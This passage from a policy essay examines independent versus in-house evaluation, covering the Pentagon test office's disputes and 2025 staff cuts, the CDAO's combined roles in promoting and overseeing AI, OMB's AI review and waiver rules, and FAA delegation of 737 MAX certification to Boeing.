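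Thirteen weapons are too few to show how often the services' testers and the test office disagree, but the cases suggest that using different staff is weak protection by itself. The services' testers did not work for the programme offices, yet they sometimes interpreted the same data more favourably than the test office did. They told GAO that it was easier to take positions that programme offices disliked when the test office separately supported them. An independent evaluator may therefore also make insiders' evaluations more honest, and comparing the two sets of reports would not reveal this effect.

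### Arguing about the test instead of the result

In theory, a mission owner's most valuable power is choosing the test, so an outsider who wants to limit the owner's influence should focus on that choice. The test office does so, and it obtained more testing for eight of the 13 weapons GAO examined and more realistic testing for nine.

Some of these changes were simple. The office had soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some of the missiles failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. The Army had made more than 50 changes to the Javelin since its first operational test, but had not planned another test until over a year after full production began. For a new radar on a surveillance plane, the office kept staff who had worked on the engineering tests off the crews and had service personnel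 extract the data instead of the contractor.

Better tests can also help a programme. The office insisted on testing the Army's new version of the Apache helicopter alongside the old one. The new version scored 300 instances of lethality to the old one's 75, was about eight times as survivable, and had no friendly-fire incidents, while the old one had 34. The office would have had little reason to ask for this comparison if it had only wanted to find faults.

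Later disputes followed a similar pattern. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined ten of the most serious and found that only two involved the reporting of results. The others concerned matters such as the requirements, the threats a weapon should face and the equipment needed for a test. Several of them resemble the choices open to someone evaluating an AI tool:

- **Which version to test.** The Marine Corps planned to test a radar built with one semiconductor material, although 80% of the radars it expected to buy would use another. The office insisted on including the newer version.
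- **How many trials to run.** The Army proposed to launch and recover a mobile bridge 36 times. The office calculated that it needed at least 65 trials, and the Army planned 66.
- **Which conditions count.** The office pointed out that a self-propelled howitzer had too little protection against threats it was likely to meet. The Army responded by changing its plans so that the howitzer would travel only on cleared routes. The office cited recent combat experience against this, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief told the Army to develop and test armour for the underside.

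The analysis can matter as much as the trials. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a sensor that helps Navy helicopters aim missiles at small, fast boats. The sensor seemed to meet its requirements when results were averaged over all the test conditions, but a statistical analysis that DOT&E had pushed for showed that it clearly failed them under some conditions. An evaluator at the records office would find the same kind of failure by scoring the faxes separately.

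GAO concluded that the office had valid and substantive concerns in all ten disputes. GAO isn't a wholly neutral judge, since it also oversees the government and had opposed a plan to weaken the office in 1994. But it had no stake in any of the weapons, and it drew on interviews with both sides.

### Does independent testing cause delay?

The services have complained about the office for decades. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1993 that it was impeding reform of weapons buying through unnecessary oversight and excessive demands for detail. Service officials have said that some of the tests it wanted were unnecessary, or unrealistic with the resources available. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, was more moderate in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). He said that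 the office added value but was "burdensome", that its scope had grown and that scaling it back might make some sense.

The critics have a good argument about incentives. A programme office has to balance performance, cost and schedule, which gives it a reason to want too little testing. The test office is responsible only for testing performance. It bears little of the cost of an extra test and could be blamed for missing a fault, so it has a reason to ask for too much.

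The evidence suggests that independent testing rarely causes serious delays or costs. The test office oversaw 454 programmes between 2010 and 2014. When GAO asked service officials which of these programmes had significant disputes with the office, they named 42, or 9%. The officials were on the other side of the disputes, so they had little reason to leave any out. Over the same period, the office approved 620 test plans and rejected 14 test documents.

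Only three of the ten disputes that GAO studied closely had considerable effects on cost or schedule:

| Programme | What the office wanted | Possible or actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | An unmanned ship for missile tests too dangerous for a crew | $320 million to $470 million, of which about $230 million might be recoverable |
| F-35 fighter | Better equipment for simulating modern enemy defences | About $491 million, from outside the F-35's budget |
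| Aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion near the ship before its first deployment | A delay of one to six months |

These are large sums, but operational testing added only about 1% to the cost of a programme on average, according to the office's own 2011 analysis of 78 programmes. However, programme managers have to pay most of this late in development, when there may be little money left for changes.

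The test office also studied 115 programmes that ran at least six months late. Problems in conducting tests contributed to the delay in 26 cases and were never the only cause. In 87 cases, tests revealed faults that the weapon's makers had to fix. The office concluded that delays come from repairs rather than from testing.

The office had a stake in the result of this self-evaluation, and its choice of categories helped its case. Officials had complained to GAO about how long the office took to approve test plans, but the study had no separate category for waiting for approval. A 2011 assessment is more persuasive because the Pentagon's acquisition chief, whose side had made the complaints, commissioned it. It also found no significant evidence that testers typically caused unplanned costs or delays, although it acknowledged tension between testers and programmes.

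GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also found that people often blame test results for earlier mistakes. Programmes begin with optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform, and tests reveal the problems years later. But GAO also criticised the Pentagon's approach to testing, because finding faults so late does little to speed up development. It recommended involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly as the design develops. Independent testers can do this, but they risk becoming attached to a design they helped shape. In 1997 GAO had listed the office's membership of programme managers' working teams among the trends that could weaken its independence.

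None of these studies shows whether the office asks for the right amount of testing. That would require an estimate of how much harm the extra tests prevented, and nobody has produced one for the programmes as a whole.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added:

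| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), another account of GAO's findings, reported a fall from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. That is a cut of 76%, compared with 66% from the other starting count of 89 posts. The two counts probably cover different groups of staff. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within a week, which removed another 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

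The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after containing between 237 and 266 in each year from 2021 to 2024. GAO found that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, while the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The staff cuts therefore did not necessarily cause the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes for every authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cuts, and these ratios do not account for the loss of the contractors.

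Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he argued for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first working capability, according to GAO's 2025 report. But as of May 2026, the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

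According to sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), the decision was also partly a response to the office's plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, a missile defence system the administration wanted quickly. If the sources are right, the episode shows a weakness in the separate reporting line. The office is independent of the services, but the Secretary of Defense is in charge of both and can have his own reasons for wanting a weapon.

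Former officials disagreed about the likely effects. In *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025), one said that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services run the tests and have a robust system for doing so. This former official would have worried more about a change in testing standards, which the order did not appear to include. Greg Zacharias, once the test office's chief scientist, expected the office to "unquestionably fail" at its mission. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's testers had enough clout on their own to get problems fixed. He also thought the need for expert testers would grow as weapons used more AI.

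The M1A2 test is a reason to doubt the more relaxed view, because the Army ran it too and its testers saw no need to declare the tank unsuitable. The National Academies also describe a 1980s audit of the office in its early years, which found that it had copied material word for word from the services' documents and kept poor records of its work. The office's officials mainly blamed a shortage of staff. An office too small to do its own analysis can be legally independent and still repeat the mission owner's conclusions.

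The remaining staff told GAO in 2026 that they faced similar pressures. They had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well, and the office lacked some expertise in electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped the contract with the company that managed it. According to GAO's summary, they thought these problems made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These employees had a stake in the office's size, which could have affected their view of the risk, but the loss of access to data had already happened.

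Staff also feared that the services could avoid operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing and fielding weapons, much as the records office could avoid its safeguards by calling a new tool a pilot. The law does not explicitly put programmes on this route under the testing office's oversight. Military Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO did not report that any service had used the route to avoid tests, and the low number can't be attributed to the cuts without a figure from before May 2025 for comparison.

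### Fewer findings in public

Since the office can't stop a purchase, its influence depends heavily on who reads its reports. LaPlante called it "the hammer" because the press and Congress read its annual report, and the services know they do.

The Pentagon had restricted these reports before the cuts. The public version for 2021 left out performance data on more than 20 weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2022). On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website. The stated reason was that other countries could use AI to find weaknesses in American weapons, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. This risk is real because AI makes it much easier to piece together a weakness from scattered facts, but it applies less to old reports that foreign governments have had years to copy.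 The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found the unlinked files still on the website in mid-August and republished them. POGO (2026) argues that the removal appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified report to be written and published.

### Why the effect on weapons is still unknown

The cuts look like a natural experiment because they were large and sudden, and followed several years in which the number of programmes under oversight had barely changed. So far, the evidence covers only the office's capacity. GAO recorded fewer staff, fewer programmes under oversight and the fears of the remaining staff. It did not measure failures in the field, and Military Times notes that it identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem.

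It is too early to expect much evidence of the cuts' effects, because a weapon that skipped a demanding test in 2025 may not see heavy use for years. The office's reports have also become less reliable as evidence, because fewer testers will find fewer faults even if the weapons are just as bad. Zacharias summed this up as "No testers, no failures." A drop in reported problems could therefore reflect weaker testing rather than better weapons.

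If weapons become less reliable after 2025, the cause will be hard to isolate because other changes happened at the same time. The Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025, more than 78,000 people, and did not consistently analyse the effects, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). In November 2025 Hegseth also ordered a wider overhaul of weapons buying, which included less oversight of testing.

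By January 2026 the office's cyber programme had regained nearly all of its posts, while land warfare had 5 of its original 19. This uneven recovery might help researchers, who could compare accidents, breakdowns and expensive repairs across the different kinds of weapon, using records from outside the test office. They would have to account for the Pentagon not choosing at random which areas to restore, and for tanks and computer networks failing in different ways.

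The defence act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Lawmakers separately told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 it had missed that deadline.

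## Government offices that both promote and assess AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI across the department and also oversees whether the department uses it responsibly. By contrast, the Pentagon's test office takes no part in buying the weapons it assesses. US civil agencies combine the two roles on a smaller scale, because the official who promotes AI in each agency can also waive safeguards for it.

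### How one office came to hold both jobs

In 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to develop AI and bring it into military use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO replaced the centre in 2022. A memo that February put the CDAO in charge of AI strategy and policy, with instructions to "break down barriers" to adoption. That year the department also published a plan for Responsible AI, its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The plan gave the CDAO the central role in this work too, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

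The department saw the two jobs as compatible because it expected trust to increase adoption. In its 2022 plan, it argued that people hesitate to use AI they are unsure of, so trustworthy systems would spread faster. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption "by building trust via rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". The division was also supposed to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers".

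This reasoning holds for tools that pass their tests. When a tool fails, honest testing slows adoption, so a division that must speed up adoption has a reason to choose an easier test or call the failure minor. It might also want to streamline the testing rules, since they are among the barriers to adoption.

A promoter who wants lasting adoption has some reason to test strictly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that military users learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and avoid it. But users can only react to failures they notice, and Kane and Chaudhry also warn that people may defer too much to a model that writes fluent recommendations with precise coordinates.

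In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering, with the stated aim of driving adoption. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority, while supporters expected the combined organisation to be a "powerful innovation engine". In the Congressional Research Service's account, both sides were concerned with getting AI into use, and neither discussed who would be free to report that a tool doesn't work. Congress could set the CDAO's reporting line by law, as it has for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and now reports directly to the Secretary.

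### Empty posts and missed meetings

By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and officials believed the true number was higher. The division mainly offers guidance, which the armed services and defence agencies carry out, so the mission owners do much of the assessing themselves.

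The Responsible AI Working Council, where these organisations are supposed to sort out shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four of them told GAO that working together could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The council has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026.

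The evidence that promotion crowded out oversight is mixed. The council stopped meeting before the current administration took office, and over a year before the Pentagon's latest AI strategy. GAO linked the gap to other work, which included a toolkit for generative AI but also a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. GAO did not compare the vacancies with those in the CDAO's adoption teams, so they may reflect a general shortage of staff. GAO had earlier recommended that the CDAO set a timetable for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce, and in September 2025 it was still waiting for an update on progress.

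GAO also surveyed 10 of the department's organisations in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI use:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the tool's output continuously after deployment | 7 would, 3 did not know |
| Identifying operational risks | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI principles | 4 said the tool had none |

These answers came from the organisations that use the tools, so any bias would probably make the answers more favourable. That makes the unfavourable ones fairly credible. GAO warned that the answers can't show how common the gaps are among the other uses.

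Some of the organisations also lacked the means to assess a tool properly. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's report, says an Air Force respondent complained that companies did not reveal enough about their models' data or algorithms. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs, and the department agreed to both. Neither recommendation would separate the CDAO's two jobs.

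### A board that can waive testing rules

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and for removing "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean making it easier to test, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth saw testing rules as an obstacle.

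The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can waive testing rules that exist only in the department's policy, but not the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

The strategy also gave the CDAO several new tasks, which put the same people in charge of delivering AI and judging the results:

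| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Provide shared infrastructure, data and models for seven lead projects | CDAO |
| Choose the measures of speed, usage and effect on missions | CDAO |
| Rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact | CDAO |
| Write the benchmarks for model "objectivity", a main criterion for purchases | CDAO |
| Bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy | CDAO |
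| Supervise the CDAO and receive monthly progress reports | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Set up the board that can waive testing rules | Under secretary for research and engineering |

At the hypothetical records office, this would mean that the head supplied the tool and chose the metric, and that her boss could set up a board to cancel the test.

Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a tool and how it affects the mission. The effect on the mission is the right thing to measure, but usage is much easier to measure. Usage can mislead because staff may think a tool saves time when it doesn't, as may have happened with data analysis in the British Copilot trials.

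Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this is to be a "primary procurement criterion", though the department does not have to adopt every new model that quickly. The strategy sets no minimum period for testing.

In May 2026 the department increased the number of leading AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If each vendor releases a new model every four months, the department would have 24 models to test each year, or about one every 15 days. If a thorough test takes 30 days, testers would always have two tests under way and would finish each one on the day the model could already be in use. Kane and Chaudhry say that the department has not expanded its testing capacity to match the number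 of vendors.

Automated testing could relieve some of this pressure. In March 2026 Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reported that the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system to assess new models "as they are released". The system would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and check whether an enemy could hijack the AI. It could run the same tests on every model within days and make it harder to favour one vendor. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, and the Defense Innovation Unit also has an interest in seeing AI adopted.

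Some advocates of much more testing want the CDAO to run it. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and relies on pilot tests led by vendors. It proposes that the CDAO take over testing and that the office's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell attack the models to find weaknesses, because insiders know the missions and the classified threats. Testing would then move from the vendors to the office that promotes the tools. The memo also proposes doubling a $10 million budget for testing and research, partly with money from the $500 million set aside for AI in the combatant commands, which run military operations.

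### The case for speed

Hegseth justified the changes by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" presumably refers to models that don't reliably do what their users intend. He described military AI as a race in which American forces need to learn faster than their enemies.

Slow testing of AI, like slow testing of weapons, leaves troops with older equipment. AI test results also go out of date. If an evaluation takes six months and the vendor releases a new model every four, the results always describe a model the vendor has already replaced. The strategy relies instead on constant experiments in the field, with user feedback within days and quick updates. This resembles operational testing, but it has no pass mark fixed in advance and no independent evaluator.

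The critics accept part of this argument. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, and that it makes no sense to test a constantly changing model once and then use it forever. But they object that the department has removed the old rules without building the staff, policies and infrastructure to replace them.

Feedback from the field works well for faults that users can see and that do little harm the first time, but it works badly for choosing targets, because an update cannot undo a strike on the wrong building. Kane and Chaudhry cite reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. A strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released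 its findings by 26 November 2026, so the case allows no conclusion about testing.

The strategy's effect on speed is also unclear. The seven lead projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. If so, the power to waive rules was not enough to keep the projects on schedule, although the delay could have had many causes. The CDAO's monthly reports go to the deputy secretary and the under secretary, so outsiders can't easily check the projects' speed or the tools' quality.

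### Memorandum 11 and the missing tester

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also directs them to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

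The key sentence on testing states that measures including "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification, shall be implemented", but doesn't name anyone who must do the testing. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for making no office responsible for assurance and providing no money for it. They also blame the memorandum for the 30-day target, but that target comes from the January strategy. The memorandum directs agencies to make advanced models available "without delay" and gives no number of days.

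The memorandum gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication, which gives officials outside the Pentagon some say over the standard. But the people who write it lead organisations that want the tools, and the science adviser is also helping to plan how those organisations will get more computing power. The memorandum does not require the person who runs a test to be independent of the unit that wants the tool.

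Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen had held both kinds of job, as the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and a leader of AI adoption. He praises the memorandum for treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He points out that the previous administration had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body, NIST, for voluntary testing, while the new approach brings testing in-house. In-house testers can use classified missions and data that NIST may not have. But NIST has less of a stake in the result, because it doesn't need the tools to fight wars or gather intelligence.

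Other readers disagreed about the policy's direction. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as paying only "lip service" to civil liberties, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more careful stance than before. Michael Horowitz, Nguyen's co-author and a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with the Biden administration's memo than change, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the promises. Much depends on rules that the memorandum only orders others to write. It asks that the governance of AI in national security systems be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civil agencies, so weaknesses in the civil rules could spread to national security systems.

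### Civil agencies and the weaker reviewer

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which sets the rules for civilian agencies, requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer to "champion" its AI goals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) contrasts this role with "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Yet the officer also oversees compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI and can waive any of them for a particular tool.

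To grant a waiver, the officer must determine in writing that following the rule would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A mission owner impatient to start could easily make the second argument. However, the officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, must certify each year that it is still valid, and generally has to publish a summary. These controls are stronger than those the January strategy placed on the Pentagon's board.

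OMB did not invent this waiver process in 2025. It took the process from the memo that it replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from March 2024. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that agencies must also still test high-impact tools before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them. But independent review became weaker:

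| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or an existing test office, if not directly involved in development | Someone in the agency who was not involved in development |
| What they must review | The impact assessment and the results of real-world tests | The impact assessment |
| What they must decide | Whether the tool works as intended and its benefits outweigh its risks | Whether there are concerns or gaps |
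| Effect on approval | The review is part of the agency's release or oversight process | The official who accepts the risk sees the comments |
| After deployment | A review at least once a year that involves an internal authority outside development and operation | Periodic human review where feasible, with no requirement of independence |

At the records office, a reviewer under the 2024 memo would have seen the test results and had to judge whether the tool worked. Under the 2025 memo, the reviewer could comment on the impact assessment without seeing the tool's scores on faxes. The assessment must cover the tool's expected benefits and the quality of its data, so a careful reviewer could still notice that something was missing.

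The older rule had weaknesses too. The reviewer worked for the same agency and could be the Chief AI Officer, who was also allowed to waive the review. The reviewer read documents and did not have to repeat any tests, so even an honest reviewer could have missed that a test was too easy. Under both memos, an agency without access to a model may send its test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results, which means the vendor runs the test and could keep the questions.

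The 2025 memo also made it easier to avoid the safeguards altogether. Both memos list uses that OMB presumes to be risky. In 2024 only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use wasn't risky, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo, another official can decide this and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB can ask for the paperwork. An agency that wants to skip the safeguards will therefore often find it easier to relabel a tool than to get a waiver, so a count of waivers would miss most of the relevant cases. Agencies had relabelled 110 listed uses in the 2025 inventory. The exemption for pilots is also new. The 2024 memo encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, with strong safeguards.

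### What auditors have found in civil agencies

The two memos' rules are hard to compare. Agencies had until December 2024 to apply the 2024 safeguards. Four months later, OMB replaced them and set a new deadline of April 2026.

Audits suggest that agencies lack capacity as well as will. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had more AI uses in 2024 than in 2023, told GAO that it had difficulty complying with federal AI policies, getting enough technical resources and money, and hiring AI staff. An agency in this position might fail to test a tool properly even if nobody there cared whether it passed. Moving the testing to a separate office would not help if that office could not hire AI staff either.

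Agencies also do little to learn from each other's tests. In an audit of how the government buys AI, officials at the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons learned because their policies did not require it. GAO warned that they were missing the chance to share good practices, such as contract terms on testing. If one agency discovers that a vendor's tool fails on scanned documents, another may buy it without knowing.

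These audits cover staffing, procedures and paperwork, but none compares a tool's official test results with its performance in use. A tool that missed its independent review, as NASA's did, may still work well, and a tool with complete paperwork may have passed an easy test. To find out whether it matters that one office both promotes and assesses AI, auditors would have to retest some of the tools such offices have approved. The relabelled tools would be a good place to start. Agencies generally have to publish a summary of each decision to relabel, so auditors could draw a random sample and check whether those tools make more serious mistakes than similar ones that went through the safeguards.

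## Self-certification in aviation and in AI law

The Pentagon and the civil agencies assess tools they want to use themselves. Regulators of private companies have a different problem, because a company usually knows far more about its product and employs many more engineers than the regulator does. Some laws therefore use self-certification, in which a maker or user declares that its own product meets the rules. The European Union uses self-certification for most high-risk AI systems. The US aviation regulator has a related system, in which a manufacturer's employees approve much of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Investigators examined that system in unusual detail after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

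### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may legally delegate the testing and inspection behind a certificate to qualified private people. It has delegated work to individual engineers for decades. In 2009 it authorised Boeing's airliner division to run its own certification unit, a change that AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* described as more power to "self-certify". A new model now goes through these steps:

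1. Boeing applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and the FAA settles which safety rules apply.
2. Boeing writes certification plans that explain how it will show compliance. The FAA decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers design the aircraft, run the tests and write up the evidence.
4. For the delegated plans, employees in Boeing's certification unit decide on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence is good enough.
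5. The FAA reviews the unit's work and issues the type certificate if it agrees.
6. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The unit can issue these too, if the FAA allows it.

Boeing pays the authorised employees, but they answer to the FAA while they do certification work, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese. The unit has about 1,500 people, and at the time of the MAX an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw it. Under the older system of individual designees, engineers dealt directly with FAA staff, whereas in the new one Boeing managers stood between them.

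### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people (AP News, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025).

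Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of older 737s train in a simulator before flying the MAX. The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) describes the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, at which staff worried that if they called MCAS a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

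The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in rare conditions. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail stabiliser about four times as far, but did not submit certification documents to the FAA explaining the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set training requirements told the inspector general that they did not. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

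Delegation made these omissions harder to catch, though a regulator that did all its own certification could also have been misled. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit. The agency meant to keep the novel and dangerous features for itself, but it relied on Boeing's descriptions to identify them. A regulator that delegates routine work therefore needs its own way to determine which work is routine.

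The authorised employees were supposed to fill this gap, since they worked inside Boeing and owed a duty to the FAA. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four authorised employees knew about the test, and none reported it to the FAA.

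### Pressure and the power to overrule

Boeing surveyed its authorised employees in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision, but Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA's oversight did not ensure these employees were independent enough.

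Nobody at Boeing could lawfully order an authorised employee to approve a part, but managers could still influence that employee's pay and career, and the FAA had limited means of detecting this. The FAA could overrule the whole unit, but FAA managers could overrule the agency's engineers. The House committee describes a dispute over whether debris from a failing MAX engine could cut the cables that control the rudder. Several FAA specialists wanted better protection, Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical, and FAA managers sided with Boeing.

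The FAA itself made the decision in the rudder dispute, so taking every certification decision back from Boeing would not have helped. The FAA managers had no stake in Boeing's sales, although the committee thought they had grown too close to the company. The dispute therefore doesn't fit a simple division between lenient insiders and strict outsiders.

### The 2020 law and what followed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made four changes that bear on the conflict of interest:

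- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA approves the people whom a manufacturer chooses for its certification unit.
- Managers who interfere with authorised employees face penalties.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

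The law gave the FAA more access to evidence and some say in choosing the evaluators, but the manufacturer still paid them. It also required an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The review panel included people from NASA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, and reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. Some remained because Boeing still set the employees' salaries and decided the order of layoffs.

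The pressure continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed an authorised employee, who had found that a 737 MAX did not comply, to sign it off so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The authorised employee had at least reached the right finding, and the FAA learned of the pressure.

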